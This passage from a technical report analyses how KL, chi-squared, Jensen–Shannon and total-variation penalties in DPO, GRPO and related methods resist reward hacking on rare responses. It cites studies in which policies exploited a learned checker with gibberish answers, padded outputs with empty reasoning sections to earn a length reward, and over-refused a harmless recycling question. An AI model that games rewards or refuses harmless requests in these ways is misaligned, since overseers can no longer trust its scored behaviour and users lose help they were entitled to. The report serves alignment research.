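| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO perform equally well with β = 0.05 and one epoch, the setting that Huang and colleagues regard as standard for DPO. DPO gets steadily worse with more training, and at the lower β it fails almost completely. χPO also declines at β = 0.05, but by much less.

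At equal β, χPO's penalty is twice as steep as DPO's for small changes from the reference. A stricter comparison from the table is between χPO at β = 0.005 and DPO at β = 0.05. DPO's penalty is then five times as steep near the reference, and χPO discounts a response more than DPO does only when the response is more than about 32 times likelier than under the reference. After four epochs, χPO still wins 51.6 percent of comparisons and DPO 38.0 percent. χPO's stronger resistance at high density ratios can explain this result, but its penalty near the reference can't, because it is weaker than DPO's there.

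Another possible explanation is χPO's clip, which DPO lacks. A run of DPO with the same clip would separate the two effects.

Of the language-model experiments here, this one comes closest to testing whether a policy moves onto rare responses. The policy that lost 99.5 percent of its comparisons was presumably writing summaries that the SFT model seldom wrote. But a win rate doesn't show how rare those summaries were under the reference, or whether a few kinds of response account for the collapse. The study is also small, with one task and a single one-billion-parameter model, and Huang and colleagues call it preliminary. They describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in the table differ by a factor of ten.

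The comparison does not include a bounded penalty. Adding one would take little work, because f-DPO with Jensen–Shannon differs from DPO only in the function applied to the density ratio. If the earlier analysis is right, the policy trained with Jensen–Shannon should be at least as vulnerable as DPO's when the two penalties are equally steep near the reference.

### Chi-squared and correlated proxies

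In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested the chi-squared penalty outside preference optimization and gave a different theoretical reason for using it. They start from the premise that designers choose proxies that track the true goal in ordinary behaviour. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes in a traffic simulator with a few autonomous cars among human drivers, because the two are correlated when people drive normally.

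Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, a positive number, over the situations and actions that arise under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy gets. This definition excludes proxies that were never useful, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, but allows very large errors in situations that the reference policy rarely reaches. Some earlier work on robust planning assumed that the proxy is never wrong by more than a fixed amount, which they reject as unrealistic in many cases of reward hacking.

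Their theorem gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward, and a short derivation shows why chi-squared appears in it. Measure each reward in standard deviations from its average under the reference. Ordinary linear regression then splits the proxy into two parts:

proxy = r × (true reward) + √(1 − r²) × w

where w is the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of w under the trained policy is at most √(2 × chi-squared). Rearranging gives

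gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √(2 × chi-squared)]

If the right side is positive, the policy must be better than the reference. With the proxy in its original units, the coefficient on the square root is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a follow-up paper, gives this as the method's regularization strength. A better proxy has a higher r and therefore needs less regularization.

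Suppose a proxy is perfect except that it overrates a one-in-a-million class of average responses by 10 standard deviations. Its correlation with the true reward is still 0.99995. A policy that draws half its responses from the class gains 5 standard deviations of proxy reward. The subtracted term is also 5 (0.01 × 500), so the bound guarantees no improvement, and there is none. The correlation would be the same if the error were 10,000 standard deviations on a one-in-a-trillion class. Moving half the responses there raises both the proxy gain and the subtracted term to 5,000, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence barely changes and reverse KL only about doubles. A high correlation on ordinary behaviour restricts rare errors so little that only a penalty growing as fast as chi-squared can compensate.

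Laidlaw and colleagues ran experiments in traffic control, pandemic mitigation, blood glucose regulation, RLHF and a simple grid world. They varied the divergence (KL or chi-squared) and whether the penalty compared the probabilities of actions in each situation or the policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy encounters each situation and takes each action there. Only occupancy measures reflect how small differences in actions can add up, as when two drivers who steer slightly differently end up in very different places.

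Penalising the occupancy measure gave a higher true reward than penalising action probabilities in all the environments. The effect of the divergence was less uniform, but chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of coefficients than KL and often reached a higher true reward. The wider range agrees with the χPO results.

Only part of this carries over to language models. The advantage of occupancy measures should be smaller there, since the KL divergences of the individual tokens already add up to the KL of the whole response. A language model also gives the probability of a response directly, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the divergence with a discriminator, a network that learns from samples to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. If the reference samples contain no example of a situation, the discriminator cannot distinguish a reference probability of one in a million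 from one in a billion.

In each of these environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but unregularised training broke the correlation and pushed the true reward below the reference's. Similarly, the accuracy of Ono and colleagues' reward models fell towards chance on the policy's own responses. Both findings are averages over everything the trained policy does, so they don't show how accuracy falls as the density ratio rises. Measuring this would help predict how large an error to expect on a response that has become a thousand or a million times more likely, which is the error a penalty has to outweigh.

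### Bounded divergences in f-GRPO

*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for total variation, Jensen–Shannon, squared Hellinger, chi-squared and both KL divergences. It modifies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The f-divergence compares the distribution of above-average responses with that of below-average ones. Distance from the reference enters through β log t whichever f is chosen, so a run labelled "total variation" does not have a bounded penalty on leaving the reference.

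The paper's theory supports the same conclusion. With any of these divergences and the settings that Haldar and colleagues recommend, repeated exact optimization leads to a policy that gives only the highest-scoring responses, so the tail slope does not affect where training ends.

The experiments used models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Averaged over both model sizes and three training sets, Jensen–Shannon ranked first and total variation near the bottom. Both are bounded, so bounded divergences as a group were neither better nor worse than unbounded ones. Because the reward was based on checking the answer itself, there was little room for reward-model error.

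The paper's safety experiment did use a learned reward model. The score below averages a score for robustness (resistance to attacks and detection of toxic text) and a score for general usefulness. The KL rows use this report's names, which are swapped in the paper.

| Divergence in f-GRPO | 7 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 54.6 | 27.2 |
| Forward KL | 47.7 | 32.5 |
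| Jensen–Shannon | 46.1 | 27.2 |
| Squared Hellinger | 45.1 | 35.0 |
| Reverse KL | 40.2 | 31.3 |
| Total variation | 37.0 | 26.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 38.2 | 16.8 |

Chi-squared leads the other divergences by seven points in the larger model but ranks fifth of six in the smaller one. Haldar and colleagues say they did not set out to find the best divergence, and the table gives no basis for picking one.

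The study contains a clear case of a policy shifting toward a response that should have been rare. After ordinary GRPO training, the smaller model refused to explain how recycling could reduce a person's carbon footprint, saying it could not support violations of human rights. Refusals are common for harmful requests, but a reference model would seldom refuse this one. Mixing human preference data into the training objective largely fixed the problem. In the larger model, adding this data raised the total variation score from 37.0 to 64.3, a bigger change than any switch of divergence produced.

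### How short training hides rare responses

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the responses it samples. Sun and colleagues sampled 256 responses per step, or 25,600 by step 100, where they compared win rates. If a class of responses has a probability of one in a million and training doesn't raise it indirectly, the chance that the class appears at all is 2.5 percent. For a class with a probability of one in ten thousand, the chance is 92 percent. In a run this long, a bounded and an unbounded penalty would both leave the probability of the one-in-a-million class almost unchanged, even if their best policies differed completely. The differences in win rate must then come from common responses, or from rare ones that training made more likely indirectly.

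Even a training program that could compute the exact gradient would move slowly at first. Take a policy with one adjustable number z that gives class A with probability q = σ(z), and let Δ be the class's reward advantage. Without any penalty, the gradient of the average reward with respect to z is Δ·q(1 − q). A change in z moves q by a further factor of q(1 − q), so q grows at a rate of

Δ·q²(1 − q)²

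The time needed to raise q from a small p to one half is therefore about 1/(Δ·p), so a class that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times longer. Stopping early thus protects against rare responses much like a chi-squared penalty, whose threshold also grows like 1/p. It does so even when the penalty in the objective does not, but the protection is lost if training runs long enough.

Language models can reach a rare class of responses much faster than this calculation suggests, because their parameters are shared across responses and common optimisers enlarge the steps when gradients are small. The speed also depends on whether the reward model rewards partial progress. Suppose a class requires 20 particular word choices, each of which the reference makes half the time, so that the class has a probability of about one in a million. If the reward model gives a small bonus for each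 choice, each bonus appears in half the responses, and training can soon make all 20 choices nearly certain. If it rewards only the complete set, only about one response in a million earns the reward at first. An ordinary training run can therefore reach a class built up by small rewarded steps, such as an increasingly flattering tone, but may not reach one that depends on a single bizarre string.

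DPO and its variants never sample from the policy, so a response outside the dataset becomes more likely only as a side effect of training on other responses. The choice of divergence alone doesn't determine whether that happens.

### A test with a planted error

An experiment could isolate the effect of the penalty by adding a known error to the reward. A developer would treat one reward model as the gold standard and build the proxy by adding a bonus Δ to the reward for every response that begins with a particular harmless token. The developer could set p, the probability of these responses under the reference model, to any chosen value by adding a constant to that token's score. Because the first token alone identifies these responses, the developer could read their probability directly from the trained policy for every prompt, even when it is very small.

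The developer would then choose β for each penalty in runs without the bonus, so that all the policies gain the same amount of gold reward from legitimate improvements. The penalty should apply to whole responses, using f(t)/t for responses drawn from the policy, since the token-by-token versions are different penalties. For the smooth divergences, making them equally steep near the reference gives a rough idea of the outcome. With a bonus of 5β, where β is the reverse KL coefficient, the two-class formulas predict these shares of responses from the class:

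| Penalty | p = 10⁻² | p = 10⁻³ | p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon × 4 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Forward KL | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Reverse KL | 60% | 13% | 0.015% |
| Chi-squared | 6% | 0.6% | 0.0006% |

Total variation would give either none of the class or all of it, depending on whether the bonus exceeds its own β.

The experiment doesn't need extremely rare classes. At p = 10⁻³, the predictions for Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL already differ widely, and about one in four batches of 256 responses contains the class. A run of ordinary length would sample the class often enough for the model to learn the bonus.

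To check that training has reached the optimum, the developer could start one run from the reference policy and another from a policy that already produces responses in the class half the time. If both runs end with the same share of these responses, that share reflects the objective rather than the length of the run. If only the first run stays near the reference, slow exploration is keeping it there rather than the penalty.

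A further set of runs should add Δ to the gold reward as well, so that the class's bonus reflects a real improvement. A penalty that keeps the policy away from a rare error also keeps it away from a rare improvement, and comparing the two sets of runs would measure both effects in gold reward.

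## When is weak resistance to rare responses acceptable or useful?

Weak resistance to rare responses helps when the reference model seldom gives the best answers and the reward reliably identifies them. Mathematics and code come closest to meeting these conditions because a program can check the answers, and several developers train on such tasks with little or no KL penalty. Lowering β often lets a model trained with an ordinary reverse KL penalty reach the same answers, which weakens the case for bounded penalties.

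### When the reference underrates good answers

Suppose one class of responses is truly one point better than all others, the reward scores it correctly, and the reference produces such a response once in a million tries. The two-class formulas apply as before, but now every response outside the class is worth one point less in true reward. The table again multiplies Jensen–Shannon by 4 to match the curvature of the other smooth penalties.

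| Penalty | True reward forgone at β = 0.1 | Highest β that forgoes at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 | just under 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon × 4 | 0.007 | 0.21 |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reverse KL | 0.978 | 0.062 |
| Chi-squared | 0.99999 | 0.0000011 |

At β = 0.1, reverse KL prevents nearly all of the improvement, but lowering β to 0.062 recovers 90 percent of it. Even for a one-in-a-trillion class, a β of 0.033 is low enough. Lowering β doesn't work for chi-squared, because at a β of 0.0000011 the policy completely drops one of two equally common responses if the other scores just over two millionths of a point higher.

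A developer can also change the reference, which Lambert notes can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning instead of the instruction-tuned model. With reverse KL at β = 0.1, one round of training raises the one-in-a-million class to 2.2 percent of responses. A second round, with that policy as the new reference, raises it to 99.8 percent. With chi-squared, this takes six rounds. A class that the reward model overrates by one point spreads just as fast, unless someone checks the new responses between rounds.

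Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, vary the penalty by problem instead. They sample eight responses to each training problem from the starting model. If most are correct (at least six for Llama 3.1 8B), they penalise divergence on that problem. They use no penalty on the harder problems, where it could keep the policy from finding better solutions. In one experiment, they trained the model to write database queries on 8,958 problems and applied a Jensen–Shannon penalty to 2,248 of them. The model answered 62.8 percent of test questions correctly on the first attempt. Applying the penalty to every problem lowered this to 57.4 percent, below the 58.5 percent achieved with no penalty.

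We would expect that drop if the reference gives too little probability to good answers to hard problems. But Li and colleagues also attribute the drop to how this version handles hard problems, where the model can simply imitate the one correct response saved for each. The wider penalty also improved the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, from 72.4 to 76.6 percent.

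The same experiments also show that Jensen–Shannon and forward KL preserve old skills better than reverse KL. After the database training, the model's average score on mathematics fell from 60.4 to 48.5 with reverse KL, but was 60.2 with Jensen–Shannon and 61.0 with forward KL. Both penalties use saved correct responses from the starting model, which almost never include a rare one, so they work by keeping ordinary responses likely. Lambert also reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that forward KL, measured on the new task, closely tracks how much a model forgets (R² = 0.96). A developer whose main worry is forgetting therefore has a reason to choose a penalty with a finite tail slope.

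### Training on checked answers without a KL penalty

Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University removed the KL penalty from GRPO in *DAPO* (2025). They argue that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. To avoid reward hacking, they also replaced the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. Their 32-billion-parameter model rose from near zero to 50 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Ordinary GRPO reached 30 percent. The paper's step-by-step comparison attributes the gain over ordinary GRPO to other changes and doesn't isolate the effect of removing the KL penalty.

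Response length helps explain why a KL penalty hinders training. *DAPO* sets an expected maximum of 16,384 tokens. If the average KL from the reference is only 0.01 per token, a response of that length has a total KL of 164. At β = 0.04 the penalty is 6.6, more than three times the two-point gap between a right and a wrong answer. A Jensen–Shannon penalty on whole responses could not exceed 0.028 at the same β. For responses this long, it would usually be near that maximum whatever the policy wrote, so it would have almost the same effect as no penalty.

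DAPO still limits single updates, because it stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 1.28 times its value at the start of the step. This slows the growth of rare tokens but doesn't limit how probable they can eventually become. A token that grows by the full 28 percent at each step rises from a probability of one in a million to one half in 54 steps.

DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a KL term in the objective, but finds that the best strength varies by domain and that a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics.

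The evidence for small weights comes from individual training recipes. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares a penalty weight β of 0.001 with GRPO's original default of 0.04. The smaller weight scored 0.7 to 2.4 points better on three of four measures, and the larger one led to about 200 steps of long, often nonsensical responses. *Euston* (2026) also uses 0.001, with a program that checks whether the final answer is "True" or "False". Because there is no judge model, the policy can't gain reward by flattering one. But with only two possible answers, a response can often give the right answer even if its reasoning is unsound.

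*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports, by contrast, that removing the KL penalty easily led to a collapse in training, and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented it. The penalty must have helped by steadying training rather than by resisting rare responses. If a correct answer earns one point, reverse KL at this β lets the policy adopt any class of responses whose reference probability is above about e^(−10,000).

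### GRPO's KL term can behave like forward KL

Some of the trouble blamed on KL penalties may come from how training programs estimate them. The original form of GRPO uses the estimate 1/t − 1 + log t for each token, which Sun and colleagues also tested in their AlpacaFarm runs. GRPO differentiates this expression directly. A small increase in the log probability of a sampled token then changes the penalty at a rate of

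1 − 1/t

The rate is −999 for a token that has become a thousand times less likely than under the reference. *DeepSeek-V3.2* identifies such large weights as a cause of noisy updates and unstable training.

Large values of t matter more for rare responses, and the rate never exceeds 1 there. The rate equals the derivative of the function f that defines forward KL, when f is normalised to have zero slope at t = 1. Averaged over tokens sampled from the current policy, the resulting gradient is exactly the gradient of forward KL at each token. A developer who believes the program penalises reverse KL may therefore be using a penalty with a finite tail slope.

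DeepSeek's correction multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that produced the sample. When the two policies agree, the rate becomes log t, the correct value for reverse KL. For a token that is a thousand times more likely than before, the correction raises the rate from 0.999 to 6.9. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) gives the general formula, in which the exact gradient has a second term for the change in what the policy samples, which direct differentiation omits.

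The original and corrected rates differ most when a response is rare because of a single token. If one token becomes a million times more likely, the original rate is 1 and the corrected rate is 13.8. If twenty tokens each become twice as likely, the response also becomes about a million times more likely, but the original rates add up to 10 and the corrected rates to 13.9.

### Have policies exploited answer checkers?

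A model used as a checker can have the same weaknesses as a reward model. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained policies on mathematics with several checkers and used GPT-4o as an independent judge. With a fine-tuned checker of 1.5 billion parameters, the training reward departed sharply from GPT-4o's judgement after about 450 iterations. Most of the exploits were single symbols or gibberish, which a reference model would rarely give as an answer. The rule-based checker remained stable.

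Models can exploit simple rules too when those rules reward something other than a correct answer. In the visual-spatial experiments, some responses followed the required format but left the reasoning section empty. The researchers added a reward for length, and some later responses earned it by adding more empty sections.

The KL weights in these recipes are too small to stop a rare exploit. Suppose every response to a question earns zero, except for a one-in-a-million string that fools the checker and earns a full point. Reverse KL keeps that string below half of all responses only if β is above 0.072, and the recipes above use 0.04 or less. Protection therefore comes mostly from the checker's accuracy rather than the choice of divergence.

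Training can still fail when the checker is accurate. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) report runs on checked answers in which accuracy improved and then suddenly collapsed, including runs with KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties. They attribute the collapse to the policy concentrating on one way of solving problems. They prove that neither penalty can rule out such concentration once the best strategy's reward advantage, divided by β, is large enough.

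The size of that advantage depends on the penalty. With four equally common strategies, one best and the other three tied for second, the best strategy reaches 99 percent of responses at an advantage of 5.7β under reverse KL and 8.2β under Jensen–Shannon multiplied by 4. Jensen–Shannon, the bounded penalty, is therefore stronger when all the strategies are common. The reported accuracy results don't show which penalty is better. For the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, KL beat Jensen–Shannon by 3.3 points on the 2026 AIME and lost by the same margin on the 2025 one. With 30 problems and four attempts at each, each gap is four answers out of 120.

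### When KL is infinite but behaviour hardly differs

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies writing assistants that learn from how users correct the assistants' drafts. The less a user has to edit, the better the draft. The proofs first show that the trained policy is close to the best policy in total variation, and must then convert this into a statement about the amount of editing and the KL penalty.

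The second step can fail. Suppose the reference and the best policy never give a certain response, and the trained policy gives it with a small probability ε. The trained policy is within ε of the best one in total variation, but its KL divergence from the reference is infinite. Misra and colleagues avoid this by assuming a limit on how far any density ratio can be from 1. If V is that limit on β·∣log t∣ and c is the largest possible editing cost, the loss on the KL-penalised objective is at most

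2ε(c + V)

A total variation penalty does not require the assumption that density ratios are bounded. By the triangle inequality, the penalties of two policies within ε of each other differ by at most βε. With ε = 0.01, c = 1, β = 0.1 and density ratios of up to a million, the KL bound is 0.048. The same argument gives a bound of 0.021 for total variation.

Probabilities of exactly zero can occur in practice. Developers often truncate sampling so that the model never picks very unlikely tokens. DeepSeek does this during reinforcement learning and applies the same exclusions to the policy being trained, so that the sampling and training policies choose from the same tokens. A target that contains only correct answers also gives every incorrect answer zero probability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reverse KL to such a target is unusable as an objective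 because it is infinite for any policy that ever errs. Forward KL (from the target to the policy) and Jensen–Shannon divergence both stay small for a policy that matches the target apart from rare errors.

Small probabilities are hard to measure even when none are zero. DeepSeek notes that the program that generates responses may differ slightly from the one that trains the model. Suppose a policy produces a class of responses 1 percent of the time, and a developer mistakenly records the class's reference probability as 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁶. Reverse KL rises from 0.08 to 0.15 and chi-squared from 50 to 50,000, while Jensen–Shannon changes by about 0.000005. Jensen–Shannon hardly reacts to a thousandfold difference in reference probability, whether the difference is real or a measurement error, so the property that makes it stable here also makes it resist rare responses only weakly.

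A divergence with a bounded value can still produce an unbounded training signal. *DRIFT* (2026), which trains a student model to imitate a teacher, describes the Jensen–Shannon signal for each token as bounded. But *MaD-RL* (2026) finds that a reward based on Jensen–Shannon needs smoothing, much as KL does. That reward's signal is bounded for outcomes the policy produces too often, but unbounded for outcomes it almost never produces.

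Developers can also keep reverse KL and smooth the reference distribution. If they raise the reference probability of every class of concern to at least 10⁻⁹, giving one of those classes 1 percent of responses adds at most about 0.15 to the two-class KL. The penalty is still larger for a class with a reference probability of one in a million than for a class at one in a thousand.

### Adding a small unbounded term

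A developer can also combine a bounded penalty with an unbounded one. Let w be the weight of the added term, so that the penalty is

β × (Jensen–Shannon + w × added divergence)

The derivatives add up, and so do the thresholds from the two-class problem. For small p, the reward advantage that moves half the responses onto the rare class is

with reverse KL: β × [0.55 + w·log(1/p)]
with chi-squared: β × [0.55 + w/(2p)]

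The table gives this advantage in units of β.

| Penalty | p = 10⁻³ | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon alone | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| + 0.05 × reverse KL | 0.89 | 1.24 | 1.93 |
| + 0.7 × reverse KL | 5.4 | 10.2 | 19.9 |
| + 0.00001 × chi-squared | 0.55 | 5.5 | 5 million |

Any positive weight on reverse KL makes the threshold grow without limit as p falls, but with a small weight it grows too slowly to be useful. If a one-point error favors a class of responses with a probability of one in a million, keeping that class below half of responses at β = 0.1 requires w = 0.68. The reverse KL term then has a total weight of 0.068, compared with the 0.072 it would need on its own, so the Jensen–Shannon term contributes almost nothing.

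By contrast, a small chi-squared term has little effect on classes much more common than w and dominates for much rarer ones. A developer can therefore choose w according to how rare a class must be before the data contain too few examples of it. In the earlier example of 90,000 preference pairs, a class with a reference probability of 10⁻⁵ appears about twice among the 180,000 responses. If the reward overrates that class by one point and β = 0.1, a w of about 0.0002 limits it to half of responses. The same w limits a class ten times rarer to about 5 percent and one ten thousand times rarer to about 0.005 percent, whether the extra point is an error or correct.

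Restoring the guarantee behind χPO requires a much larger weight w on the chi-squared term. Reward error that optimization can exploit can add as much as ε²/(2βw) to the loss, where ε is the root-mean-square reward error under the reference. With ε = 0.05, β = 0.1 and w = 0.0002, this is about 60 points, so the bound is useless when rewards range over one point. Against a competitor with a coverage coefficient of 4, the best w is 0.25, which gives the chi-squared term a total weight of 0.025, the same as it would have alone. Keeping the Jensen–Shannon term as well raises the loss bound of 0.2 by at most 0.069.

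### Accuracy, fresh feedback and harm

How much resistance a developer needs depends first on how often a high score for a rare response is correct. Suppose one rare class of responses in a thousand is a real improvement, and the reward model gives the same high score to 1 percent of the classes that are not. Only 9 percent of the high-scoring classes are then real improvements. With a checker that wrongly gives the high score to only one in 100,000 of the classes that are not improvements, 99 percent of the high-scoring classes are real improvements. A bounded penalty, or no penalty, can be sensible with such a checker but reckless with the reward model, even though the reward model correctly scores about 99 percent of the classes that are not improvements.

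The score must be more reliable when a mistake would do more harm. If a real improvement adds one point of true reward and a mistaken move loses h points, moving to a high-scoring rare class raises true reward on average only when the score is correct with probability above h/(1 + h). This threshold is one half when h is 1 and 99 percent when h is 99.

Fresh feedback makes mistakes less harmful if it arrives before the public sees the responses. A developer who collects judgements throughout training can therefore accept weaker resistance to rare responses and gain the rare improvements sooner. A developer who trains against a fixed reward model has more reason to add a chi-squared penalty or keep β high. If the true reward is bounded and the policy needs to change only slightly, a tight limit on total variation can also cap the average loss in true reward, whatever the reward model's errors.

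Averages are a poor guide when one response can do serious harm. Suppose a service gives a million responses a day, the reference produces a harmful class of response once in a million, and the reward model overrates that class by one point. At β = 0.1, the two-class calculation gives about 11 harmful responses a day under chi-squared, 22,000 under reverse KL and almost a million under Jensen–Shannon multiplied by 4. A density-ratio cap of 10 would still allow ten a day. The reference itself would produce about one a day, so a developer who can't accept that needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on staying close to the reference.
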